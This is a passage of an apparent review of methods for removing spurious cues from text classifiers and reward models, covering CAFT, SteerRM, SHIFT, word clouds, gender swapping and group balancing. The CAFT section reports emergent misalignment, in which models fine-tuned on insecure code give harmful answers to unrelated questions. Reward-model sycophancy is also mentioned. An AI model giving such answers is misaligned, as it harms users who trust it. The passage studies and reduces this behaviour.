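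In the surgeon example, projecting out the direction $(-1, 1)$ changes the female surgeon's feature values from 2 and 4 to 3 and 3, and a male surgeon's values from 4 and 2 to 3 and 3. Disabling a latent for women would leave the man's values unchanged, because that latent is inactive for him. Projection is therefore more thorough, but it also removes anything else the model represents along the same direction.

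The researchers took directions from two sources, the latents of a sparse autoencoder and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the model's activity varies most. In both cases they examined what the directions responded to and chose which ones to remove. They didn't use any examples of the situation in which they would later test the model.

Two of their tasks had a spurious cue in every training example. In the first, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but the training data also linked gender to profession. In the second, each example contained two multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as sports, sentiment or grammar, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other. The researchers tested the models on data with the correlation reversed, so a model that relied on the cue would get nearly everything wrong.

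With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the wrong rule in the pronoun task and in most versions of the two-question task. With CAFT, accuracy on the reversed data rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Autoencoder latents worked better than principal components on these tasks. The success is notable because fine-tuning could change the whole model, and so could have rebuilt the cue in other directions.

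CAFT failed when the researchers couldn't separate the two concepts. In one version of the two-question task, the model had to distinguish a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns. Both are about grammar, and the researchers struggled to find directions that belonged to only one of them. Even when the directions are right, the model may work around the projection or learn another unintended rule that the researchers didn't anticipate.

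These tasks, too, may have an easier solution, since a developer who knows which question the model should ignore could delete it. The researchers chose tasks that were easy to evaluate and did not claim that CAFT was the best way to solve them. They intend CAFT for cases where a developer can't supply data that would correct the problem.

Their third task has no such spurious cue. A language model fine-tuned to write code with security flaws can begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues removed directions that responded to text about subjects such as crime, violence and secrets. This reduced misaligned answers by a factor of ten, while the models still learned to write insecure code. On this task, principal components worked better than latents, reducing misaligned answers 18-fold for a Qwen model and 6-fold for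 a Mistral model.

This third task is also a better test of human judgement than the SHIFT experiment. Directions the researchers chose by interpretation reduced misalignment more than random or top-ranked directions did. Training on fewer examples didn't explain the improvement. At the same level of insecure code, the models trained with CAFT gave far fewer misaligned answers. But choosing the directions took a lot of manual work, and the researchers found automated interpretation less reliable.

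### Reward models

A reward model scores answers to prompts, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Like a text classifier, it can pick up spurious cues, such as an answer's length or formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text.

The researchers had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown and make a plain copy of each by removing only the markup. For every latent, a program measured how much more active it was on the formatted answers. It ranked the latents by the average of this difference divided by its variance, after rescaling both, so latents that responded strongly and consistently ranked high. The researchers then disabled the top ten, choosing them by rank alone. When they looked up top-ranked latents afterwards, they found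 that these responded to markup such as the asterisks around bold text.

Sun and colleagues tested six reward models, each with about eight billion parameters. The better-formatted answer is wrong in the Hard part of the benchmark and right in the Easy part. Disabling the latents raised average accuracy on the Hard part by 7.3 points, to 53.5%, and lowered it on the Easy part by 5.1 points, to 83.0%. Accuracy fell by one point when both answers had the same formatting.

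A loss on the Easy part is expected, because the cue being removed happened to give the right answer there. But a model unaffected by formatting should do about equally well on both parts, and the gap between them shrank only from about 42 points to 29.5. By this measure, SteerRM removed only about 30% of the bias.

The researchers argue that the autoencoder is necessary because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's activity did severe damage. One model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the Hard part but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the Easy part, which suggests that the subtraction reversed the model's preference from formatted to plain text. Subtraction is a crude alternative because it applies the full correction at every chosen layer, even to answers without formatting. A method such as LEACE would be a stronger alternative to compare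 against. The main comparison also omits the counterpart of word deletion, stripping the Markdown from every answer before the reward model scores it.

Disabling the ten latents worked less well in other models. Sun and colleagues had found the latents on one reward model and then disabled them in the other five. Accuracy on the Hard part rose in all five, but Tulu's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the Easy part and from 66.5% to 60.0% overall. The models evidently share these latents but use them differently, so knowing what a latent responds to is not enough to predict what disabling it will do.

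Formatting is a surface cue, and most of the latents that detect it are in the first few layers. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to recognise from single words. *BiasReducer* (2026) deals with sycophancy, length and confidence in reward models by training certain dimensions of an autoencoder-like network to represent them. For length, it uses answers rewritten to be longer or shorter. This extra training is needed because sparsity alone doesn't determine which latent will represent which property. With it, nobody has to search for the right latents, but someone has to name the biases in advance, so unlike SHIFT, the method can't reveal unexpected ones.

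To reduce the computation needed for the search, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace SHIFT's gradients with a regression that predicts the label from the latents and pushes most of the weights to zero. The regression needs only a recording of the model's activity, with no backward passes. In experiments with models of up to nine billion parameters, they report accuracy comparable to existing methods with much less computation. A person would still have to judge the latents that the regression selects.

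## Tests of how well people and language models judge features

Someone who misreads a feature may discard good evidence or leave a spurious cue in place. FIND's ranking experiment measured how well people read features only by the effect on accuracy. In the SHIFT experiment, a program had already narrowed the choice so much that the judges had few chances to make mistakes. Other studies have tested more directly how well people and language models judge features.

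### Predicting a model from its features

A person can read every feature of a large network correctly and still not know how it classifies, because there are too many features to keep in mind. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's hidden features but fitted a new final layer that uses only a few of them. In its simplest form, the fitting minimises

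$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\mathbf{x}_n+\beta_0-y_n)^2+\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i\beta_i^2+\alpha\sum_i|\beta_i|\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_n$ contains the features of training example $n$, $y_n$ is its target, $\boldsymbol\beta$ contains the weights and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and $\alpha$ divides it between the squares of the weights and their absolute values. The penalty on absolute values makes the layer sparse, because weights that contribute little become exactly zero. The penalty on squares hardly discourages small weights, since a weight of 0.01 has a square of only 0.0001.

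Wong and colleagues fitted a series of such layers and chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. The table shows the accuracy of two BERT classifiers when their final layers could use all their features, only the five with the largest weights, or all but those five.

| Task | Final layer | All features | Top five | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
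| Film reviews | Sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | Ordinary | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 |
| Toxic comments | Sparse | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on both tasks. The ordinary film-review classifier does barely better than chance with only the five features that have the largest weights, and its accuracy hardly drops when they are removed, so studying only those five would reveal very little about how it works. The sparse version relies entirely on five features.

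The researchers then tested whether people could predict a model's behaviour from a few features. They used photographs rather than text, so the test is only indirect evidence about word clouds. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw pictures of five features that an image classifier used to recognise a class of object, along with each feature's weight. A program had generated each picture to activate one feature as strongly as possible. The workers, who were not told the class, chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The right answer was the photograph that the classifier gave the highest probability of belonging to that class.

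Workers chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse final layer and 35.6% of the time with the ordinary one. Guessing would give 33.3%. Each layer had about 1,000 tasks, with up to five workers on each task. In some tasks, the right answer was a photograph of something else that the classifier treated as similar to the class. Workers who saw the sparse layer's features still got 57.3% of these right, so they were doing more than recognising the object.

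Both layers draw on the same hidden features, but the sparse layer relies on fewer of them, so five features reveal more of its decision. That could explain the gap between 63.0% and 35.6% even if the sparse layer didn't make each picture easier to read. On a similar pair of layers, the top ten features for each class gave 45.8% accuracy with the sparse layer and 29.0% with the ordinary one, though the two layers were about equally accurate with all their features. The sparse layer may also have selected clearer features, and Wong and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

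Another of their experiments tests recognition better because it has a control. They collected photographs that the sparse classifier got wrong because of a single feature, so that setting this feature to zero corrected the prediction. Workers said the feature's picture matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. People could evidently see what had triggered the mistake and weren't just agreeing with whatever the researchers showed them.

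Workers also answered a question similar to FIND's. They looked at photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described any pattern the photographs shared, and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. The researchers had no correct answers to compare these judgements against, but they checked a few by editing photographs. For example, workers had identified water as a spurious cue for "snorkel", and adding water to photographs of other objects made the classifier predict "snorkel".

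### Word clouds of toxicity classifiers

For text, Wong and colleagues read the word clouds themselves. They used LIME to estimate how much each word in a sentence raised or lowered a feature's value, averaged these estimates over all the validation sentences containing that word, and displayed the 30 words with the highest averages. Their clouds show single words instead of the phrases shown in FIND's.

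They first tested the clouds without a human judge. A program replaced a word in a film review with one that had the opposite effect on the same feature, such as "marvel" with "failure". This reversed the sparse classifier's prediction 73.1% of the time and the ordinary classifier's 52.2%. The clouds therefore give some accurate information about what affects the predictions, and more when the predictions depend on few features.

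The researchers then examined two BERT classifiers for toxic comments. Toxic-BERT was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. With a sparse final layer, 27% of the words in the clouds for toxicity referred to nationalities, religions or sexual identities. The bias was much harder to see with the ordinary final layer, where such words made up only 7.5% of the clouds for the ten features with the largest weights.

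The developers of the second classifier, Debiased-BERT, had trained it to reduce this bias. Identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words in the clouds for harmless comments. Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version had classified correctly, and the sparse version then relabeled 74.4% of them as harmless. The ordinary version relabeled 62.2% of the same comments. The printed examples were borderline, with toxicity scores that fell from just above 0.5 to just below it. The researchers don't report how often adding an unrelated word would have had the same effect.

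Still, the clouds helped Wong and colleagues find a bias opposite to the one the developers had tried to remove. A developer who checked only whether the old bias was gone could easily have missed it. But Wong and colleagues already suspected that identity words mattered, so their discovery doesn't show that someone without that suspicion would notice those words.

### Ratings of latents and neurons

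In an appendix to the SHIFT paper, Marks and colleagues compare how interpretable people found sparse autoencoder latents and ordinary neurons. Raters saw the tokens that activated a feature most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers disabled the feature, and passages with its activity marked in shades of blue. They described the feature and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings.

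| How the researchers chose the features | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 most influential in matching verbs to subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 most influential in classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The latents that matter for the biography task are much clearer than typical ones, probably because many of them respond to a few pronouns or names. This helps SHIFT, because its user only has to look at the influential latents. But the biography task may also make judging latents look easier than it would be on other tasks.

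The raters whom Marks and colleagues call crowdworkers were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited from a Slack channel. Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would disagree more. FIND's Mechanical Turk workers were much closer to a random sample.

High ratings don't guarantee correct readings, because raters only reported how interpretable a feature seemed. Marks and colleagues noticed that they often described a feature by its subject matter, such as "text about politics", and overlooked its grammatical role, such as responding to plural nouns. A rater who made this mistake could still give a high rating. The same mistake could lead someone debugging a classifier to keep a feature that seemed to be about nursing but responded to any plural noun.

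### What short snippets leave out

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) watched people look for interesting latents in a text classifier. Their tool, SAEfarer, displays the latents of a BERT model that sorts news articles from the AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The autoencoder has 6,144 latents, of which eight are active on each token. There are far too many latents to read one by one, so the user needs a ranking.

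SAEfarer ranks latents by the model's predictions and errors on the articles that activate them. For each latent, it collects every article with at least one activating token and counts how many fall into each combination of true and predicted class. A user who wants to know why the model misclassifies technology news as business news can rank latents by the share of their articles that are labeled Sci/Tech but classified as Business. If a latent is active in 200 articles and 30 of them are such errors, its score is 15%. The user can also rank latents by overall error rate or by how often the model predicts a particular class.

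This ranking needs only the ordinary class labels, so it could reveal a cue that nobody has annotated. But it shows only that a latent and an error occur together. A latent for company names might be active in many misclassified articles without causing any of the mistakes. SHIFT avoids this problem by estimating each latent's effect on the loss. SAEfarer's ranking also doesn't account for how strongly a latent is active, so a weak activation on a single token counts as much as a strong one.

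Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They liked the rankings, and their answers to a standard usability questionnaire averaged 79 out of 100. But they had trouble with the examples, which showed only the most active token and a few tokens around it. Some students found latents with high error rates and couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the articles were mislabeled. The examples were also sometimes too short to show what a latent represented.

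Some students also struggled to reproduce the activity they saw in the examples. The tool lets users enter text and see whether it activates a latent, but a snippet copied from an example could activate the latent differently than the original article did. In BERT, every token's representation can depend on the whole text, so the cause of the activity may lie outside the snippet. This is much less of a problem with the convolutional networks in FIND, where a feature's value depends only on the two to four words in its winning phrase.

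Showing people only a latent's strongest examples can also mislead them. One latent's highest activations suggested that it represented nuclear weapons, but at lower levels it responded to international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the space shuttle and weakly to "shuttled" in an unrelated sentence. A person who disables such a latent after seeing only its strongest examples also removes all its weaker responses, which they haven't seen.

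Kerrigan and colleagues designed the pilot to test whether the tool was usable. It included no questions with known answers about what the latents represented, so it doesn't show how often the students were right. A useful next experiment would be to plant a known cue in the news articles and measure how many people find it.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

An even more serious problem is that a feature can seem to have a clear meaning in one set of texts but not in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in a BERT model that they had not trained further for any task. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that the last layer computes for a special marker at the start of the sentence. They call each of these numbers a neuron, and they looked for the sentences that gave individual neurons their highest values.

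The top sentences for neuron 221 from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. Those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each set suggests a simple meaning for the neuron, but none of these meanings fits the other two sets.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activity, and the rest contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them.

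Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The much lower rate for random sets shows that the patterns were not purely imaginary. But the top sentences for random directions, which are not units the model learned, looked just as meaningful as those for neurons. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that someone has found a unit with a single meaning. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets.

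Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar representations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. The furthest sentences in one dataset may therefore have nothing in common with those in another.

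Some directions have a more general meaning. The researchers counted how often a word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 27.0% of the word-neuron pairs they examined in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia datasets. For 5.9% of the pairs, the word's frequency changed the same way in both datasets. If the datasets were unrelated, the expected figure would be about 3.1%, so there is some consistency, but most patterns in one dataset don't carry over to the other.

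FIND makes its word clouds from the classifier's own training texts, so they should at least be accurate for similar texts. If developers use the classifier on other texts, though, the same feature may respond to something that never appeared in its cloud. SHIFT's user, by contrast, reads passages from a large general collection, while the classifier reads biographies. A latent could respond to a hospital setting in the general passages and to women's names in the biographies. Showing the user passages from both sources would be an easy precaution.

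Bolukbasi and colleagues tested only neurons and random directions, but a later experiment suggests that latents can also look more meaningful than they are. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Pythia-1B and on an untrained copy of it with random weights. They then had another language model, GPT-4o mini, describe each latent and use the description to predict which new texts would activate it.

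The latents from the trained model scored only slightly higher than those from the random model. Even an untrained network receives different inputs for different words, so its latents can respond consistently to particular words. A correct description of when a latent is active therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the concept, let alone that a classifier uses it. The gap was much larger in a test that disabled latents to remove a spurious cue, but the researchers warn against comparing the scores of such different models too closely.

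### A language model as the judge

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues adapted SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, replacing its human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The prompt contained four worked examples, the five passages from 10,000 web texts that most activated a latent, and the five tokens that the latent most promoted. Claude summarised the evidence and then rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the latent related to each concept, such as gender or a profession.

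The researchers rated 60 examples by hand, looked at where Claude's ratings differed and revised the prompt. They measured the remaining agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and the researchers considered anything above 0.4 reasonable.

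These values are compatible with many mistakes. If both judges labeled half of the latents as related to gender, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on 72% and disagreed on about 17 out of 60. The corresponding agreement for profession would be 79%. The researchers probably measured kappa on the same 60 examples they had used to improve the prompt, so agreement on new latents could be lower.

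Claude's typical mistake was to rate a latent 0 when it was related to the concept. The researchers therefore counted any rating of 1 or more as related, even though a 1 meant that only single tokens were distantly connected to the concept. This precaution is sensible because the automated version of SHIFT disables latents that seem unrelated to the profession. If Claude rates a latent about nursing as unrelated, the classifier loses evidence it needs.

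### Scoring the repaired classifier

Karvonen and colleagues measured success by how much of the possible improvement a set of disabled latents achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

$A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the latents are off, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. In the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M, the three values were 61.9%, 88.5% and 93.0%, so the score is

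$$S = \frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = \frac{26.6}{31.1} \approx 0.86$$

Disabling the neurons most responsible for gender accuracy would score 0.44, and disabling random latents would score about 0.

The score uses average accuracy, so it can hide large differences between groups. The latent skyline, in which a program chose the latents, also scores 0.86, although its worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower than when the researchers chose them. Higher worst-group accuracy was the only clear advantage of the researchers' selection, and comparing judges by this score would have missed it.

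A high score doesn't always mean less bias. Many of the classifiers that Karvonen and colleagues built on Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession rather than gender. To get a measurable change, they disabled latents for profession and checked whether the classifier became better at identifying gender. For professors and nurses, its gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83%, while its profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. This is a reasonable test of whether an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but it doesn't produce a useful classifier.

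Across many autoencoders, the scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so one set of scores accounts for about 66% of the variation in the other. The filter therefore made only a moderate difference to which autoencoters scored higher. The correlation can't show whether Claude's judgements improved the classifiers, because it would be the same if the filter had raised or lowered every score by 0.1.

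### Choosing latents without a judge

The version without a judge still needs a way to decide which latents carry the spurious cue. Karvonen and colleagues trained a probe to predict gender, then scored each latent by its contribution to that probe:

$$I = (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{p})\,(\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0)$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}$ is the latent's direction, $\mathbf{p}$ contains the probe's weights, and $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_0$ are the latent's average activity on texts about women and about men. Suppose $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{p}$ is 0.5 and the average activity is 3.0 for women and 0.2 for men. The latent's score is then 0.5 × (3.0 − 0.2) = 1.4. A latent that is equally active for both groups scores 0. The program disables the latents whose scores are largest in absolute value.

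This procedure uses gender labels instead of a judge, so it loses one of SHIFT's main advantages. It also needs texts in which gender and profession vary independently, because otherwise it can mistake profession for gender, as LEACE can. A developer who has suitable labels could use them to balance the training data instead, without any autoencoder.

Claude judged most of the latents selected this way to be interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues therefore dropped the language-model judge from this test in their 2025 benchmark, *SAEBench*, citing its cost and possible biases. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare autoencoders on cues with known labels, but the benchmark no longer measures how well anyone can recognise an unlabeled cue.

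The benchmark covers more than 200 autoencoders and uses four pairs of occupations and four pairs of Amazon product categories. In its main results, the program disables 20 latents, few enough for a person to realistically inspect. Autoencoders with more latents generally had ones that were easier to describe, but most types of autoencoder became worse at removing the cue as the number of latents grew. An easily described latent may cover only a small part of a concept. For example, an autoencoder with 4,096 latents might have a single latent for words about women, while an autoencoder with 65,536 might have separate latents for "she", "mother" and many others.

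Disabling more latents didn't fully solve this problem. Another likely cause is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may be active on only 95% of such words because other latents already represent the rest. A judge who sees only the latent's active examples cannot notice the missing 5%. If a latent for women's names had such gaps, a person could interpret it correctly and disable it, but the classifier could still use some of the names.

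Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, mostly avoided the decline. They removed cues better than other types at typical levels of sparsity, even though they reproduced the model's activity slightly less accurately. So a person judging latents may benefit more from a different kind of autoencoder than from one with more latents.

Programs can also select latents without labels for a cue if someone can make pairs of texts that differ only in that cue, as Sun and colleagues did by removing Markdown. Such pairs are much harder to make for unintended concepts that nobody can isolate in advance, such as those behind the harmful answers in the CAFT experiments. In those experiments, people's choices worked better than a program's ranking.

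## Comparative studies: changing the data against bias toward groups

A developer who already suspects that a classifier is biased against women can edit the training texts, add new ones, or change how often each group appears during training, all without looking inside the classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues mention such remedies but didn't test them, so a comparison with FIND has to draw on separate studies, which often measured bias differently.

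### Swapping gendered words

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried gender swapping on the sexist and harmless tweets in the Waseem dataset. A program replaces words for men with the matching words for women, and vice versa, then adds the altered tweets to the training data with their original labels. The method requires only a list of word pairs, which Park and colleagues took from an earlier crowdsourcing project.

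They measured bias with 576 pairs of sentences, made by filling templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)". The sentences in a pair differ only in gender, so an unbiased classifier should treat them alike. They measured general performance on real tweets by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random sexist tweet above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows averages over ten runs. A GRU, like an LSTM, reads a text word by word.

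| Network | FPED before | FPED after | FNED before | FNED after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.305 | 0.164 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
| GRU | 0.254 | 0.040 | 0.301 | 0.044 | 0.887 | 0.879 |
| GRU with attention | 0.306 | 0.098 | 0.315 | 0.114 | 0.890 | 0.879 |

Adding word vectors edited to remove gender stereotypes lowered the GRU's FPED to 0.027 and its FNED to 0.006. Those vectors had little effect on their own, and they raised the convolutional network's FPED to 0.337.

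These are large reductions for a small loss in AUC, but a classifier that treats both genders equally can still be inaccurate. On the template sentences, the GRU's AUC was only 0.657 after swapping, so it still often failed to tell insults from compliments. Swapping may be part of the reason. Suppose words for women appear in 30% of sexist tweets and words for men in 10%, while each appears in 10% of harmless tweets. With a swapped copy of every tweet added, both kinds of word appear in 20% of sexist tweets and 10% of harmless ones. Training on this data no longer teaches the classifier to treat "woman" and "man" differently, but it can still teach it to count either word as evidence of sexism.

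Better data helped more. Park and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on a different set of 60,000 abusive and harmless tweets, which other researchers had collected more systematically. Without debiasing, the network's FPED was 0.021 and its AUC on the templates was 0.999.

In FIND's experiment on the Waseem data, even the strictest policy lowered FPED only slightly. This result isn't directly comparable with that of gender swapping, which looks much better. FIND measured FPED on real tweets, and tweets that mention women differ from those that mention men in other ways too, so even a classifier that ignores gendered words could have unequal error rates. FIND also counted racist tweets as abusive, whereas Park and colleagues left them out and used a convolutional network with 300 filters rather than FIND's 30.

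### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues left the existing comments unchanged and added harmless ones that mention the affected groups. They listed 51 identity terms by hand and looked for those that appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. For each of these terms, they added enough harmless text to bring its share of toxic comments down to the share in the whole dataset. If a term appears in $n$ comments, $k$ of them toxic, and the overall toxic share is $r$, the number to add is

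$$m = \frac{k}{r} - n$$

Balancing the data for a single word can take thousands of added examples. The word "gay" appeared in about 0.5% of the 127,820 training comments, or about 639, and in 3% of the toxic ones. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, about 368 toxic comments contained the word. Lowering the toxic share of comments with the word to 9.6% would take roughly 3,200 more harmless examples.

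Dixon and colleagues balanced each range of comment lengths separately because toxic comments tend to be short and their networks were sensitive to length. They took the new text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and found that 99.5% of the 1,000 additions they checked were. They added 4,620 examples in total, increasing the training data by less than 4%.

They also trained a control network with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, a kind of control the FIND experiments lack. On 77,000 template sentences, FPED was 74.1 for the original network, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the balanced network. These sums are large because they cover about 50 terms and probably all ten training runs. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 0.15 to a little over 0.10. FNED fell from 36.7 to 30.7, and AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 to 0.959).

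Random text from the same source did not help, so the choice of examples mattered. The improvement also carried over from encyclopedia prose to sentences like "I am gay", although a network could easily have treated these as a different kind of text. But most of the bias remained, and the method requires someone to think of the terms first.

### Deleting gendered words

In the original Bias in Bios experiments, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". Accuracy over the 28 occupations stayed about the same. The remaining gaps between men and women still tended to be larger in occupations with a greater gender imbalance. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

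After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the pronouns, other words stood in for the missing pronouns. Their recurrent network with attention, which gives each word a weight reflecting its importance, put more weight on "women" in every occupation. They concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender wouldn't be feasible.

Pronouns also have to be deleted from the texts the network classifies after training. When the researchers gave biographies with pronouns to the network trained without them, it put more weight on "she" than the network trained with pronouns did. Its training data did not contain "she", but its word vectors place "she" close to words such as "women", which it had learned to use. A developer who deletes pronouns only from the training data could make the classifier rely on them more.

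In the 2025 reanalysis of SHIFT, deleting words worked much better than disabling features on professors and nurses. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on surgeons and nurses, the pair that FIND used. The annotator's stricter policy in the FIND experiment resembles word deletion, but disabling a feature can also discard the other words in its phrases.

### Balancing the groups

Even when no list of words captures a bias, a developer may know which group each text belongs to. They can then make the groups equally common in training. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) gives a formal definition of subsampling, the simplest way to do this. From each group $D_g$, a program draws a random subset $D_g^{ss}$ the size of the smallest group:

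$$|D_g^{ss}| = \min_{g'} |D_{g'}|$$

Subsampling across MultiNLI's six groups keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 examples, or 4.4%. Reweighting keeps every example but draws those from small groups more often. An example in MultiNLI's smallest group would come up 44 times as often as one in its largest. But a large network can memorise the few examples in a small group, and then the extra repetitions stop helping. In a small simulation in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), reweighting worked only if training stopped early enough.

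They compared both techniques with two more elaborate methods. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Suppose 900 texts have an average loss of 0.1 and 100 texts from a minority group have an average loss of 1.5, so the overall average is 0.24. Changing the two losses to 0.2 and 0.7 would raise the overall average to 0.25, which is a worse result under ordinary training. It is a better result under Group DRO because the highest group loss falls by more than half. In practice, Group DRO gradually gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses.

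Just Train Twice is for training data without group labels. A developer trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear several times. The assumption is that the first network relies on the spurious cue, so its mistakes will mostly be examples that break the pattern, such as texts about female surgeons. The mistakes will also include mislabeled and difficult texts.

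Idrissi and colleagues tested these methods with BERT on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, a collection of toxic and harmless forum comments with labels for eight identities, including female, Muslim and LGBT. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels for training | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
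|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Classes reweighted | No | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Classes subsampled | No | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Groups reweighted | Yes | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Groups subsampled | Yes | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0 | 69.9 |

On CivilComments, balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points and did at least as well as Group DRO. On MultiNLI, only Group DRO made a clear difference. Balancing appeared to gain one or two points there, but differences of that size can evidently arise by chance. MultiNLI's three classes are already almost equal, so subsampling them removes only about 300 examples, yet the score fell by 2.7 points.

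Just Train Twice did no better than reweighting the classes, which needs no group labels for training either. But every method in the table used group labels to choose its settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over these two datasets and two image datasets. So a developer without any group labels can't expect any of these methods to reach the scores in the table.

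### Retraining only the final layer

Of the methods that change the data, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is the most similar to FIND. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network normally on the flawed data. They then discard its final layer, freeze the rest, and train a new final layer on a small set of held-out validation examples that have group labels, with the same number from each group. They repeat this last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

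The method assumes that the network has already learned the relevant features but gives the spurious ones too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on the Waterbirds photographs. They trained a network on data in which the background always matched the bird, and it was 38.4% accurate on the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It had learned to recognise birds without the background, although its training never required this.

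The table compares DFR with other methods on text. The mean weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | MultiNLI: worst group | MultiNLI: mean | CivilComments: worst group | CivilComments: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| DFR | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

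DFR came close to Group DRO without group labels for the training set, although it lowered mean accuracy on CivilComments by almost five points. Just Train Twice scored about five points higher on MultiNLI here than in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, which is another reason not to trust small differences between studies.

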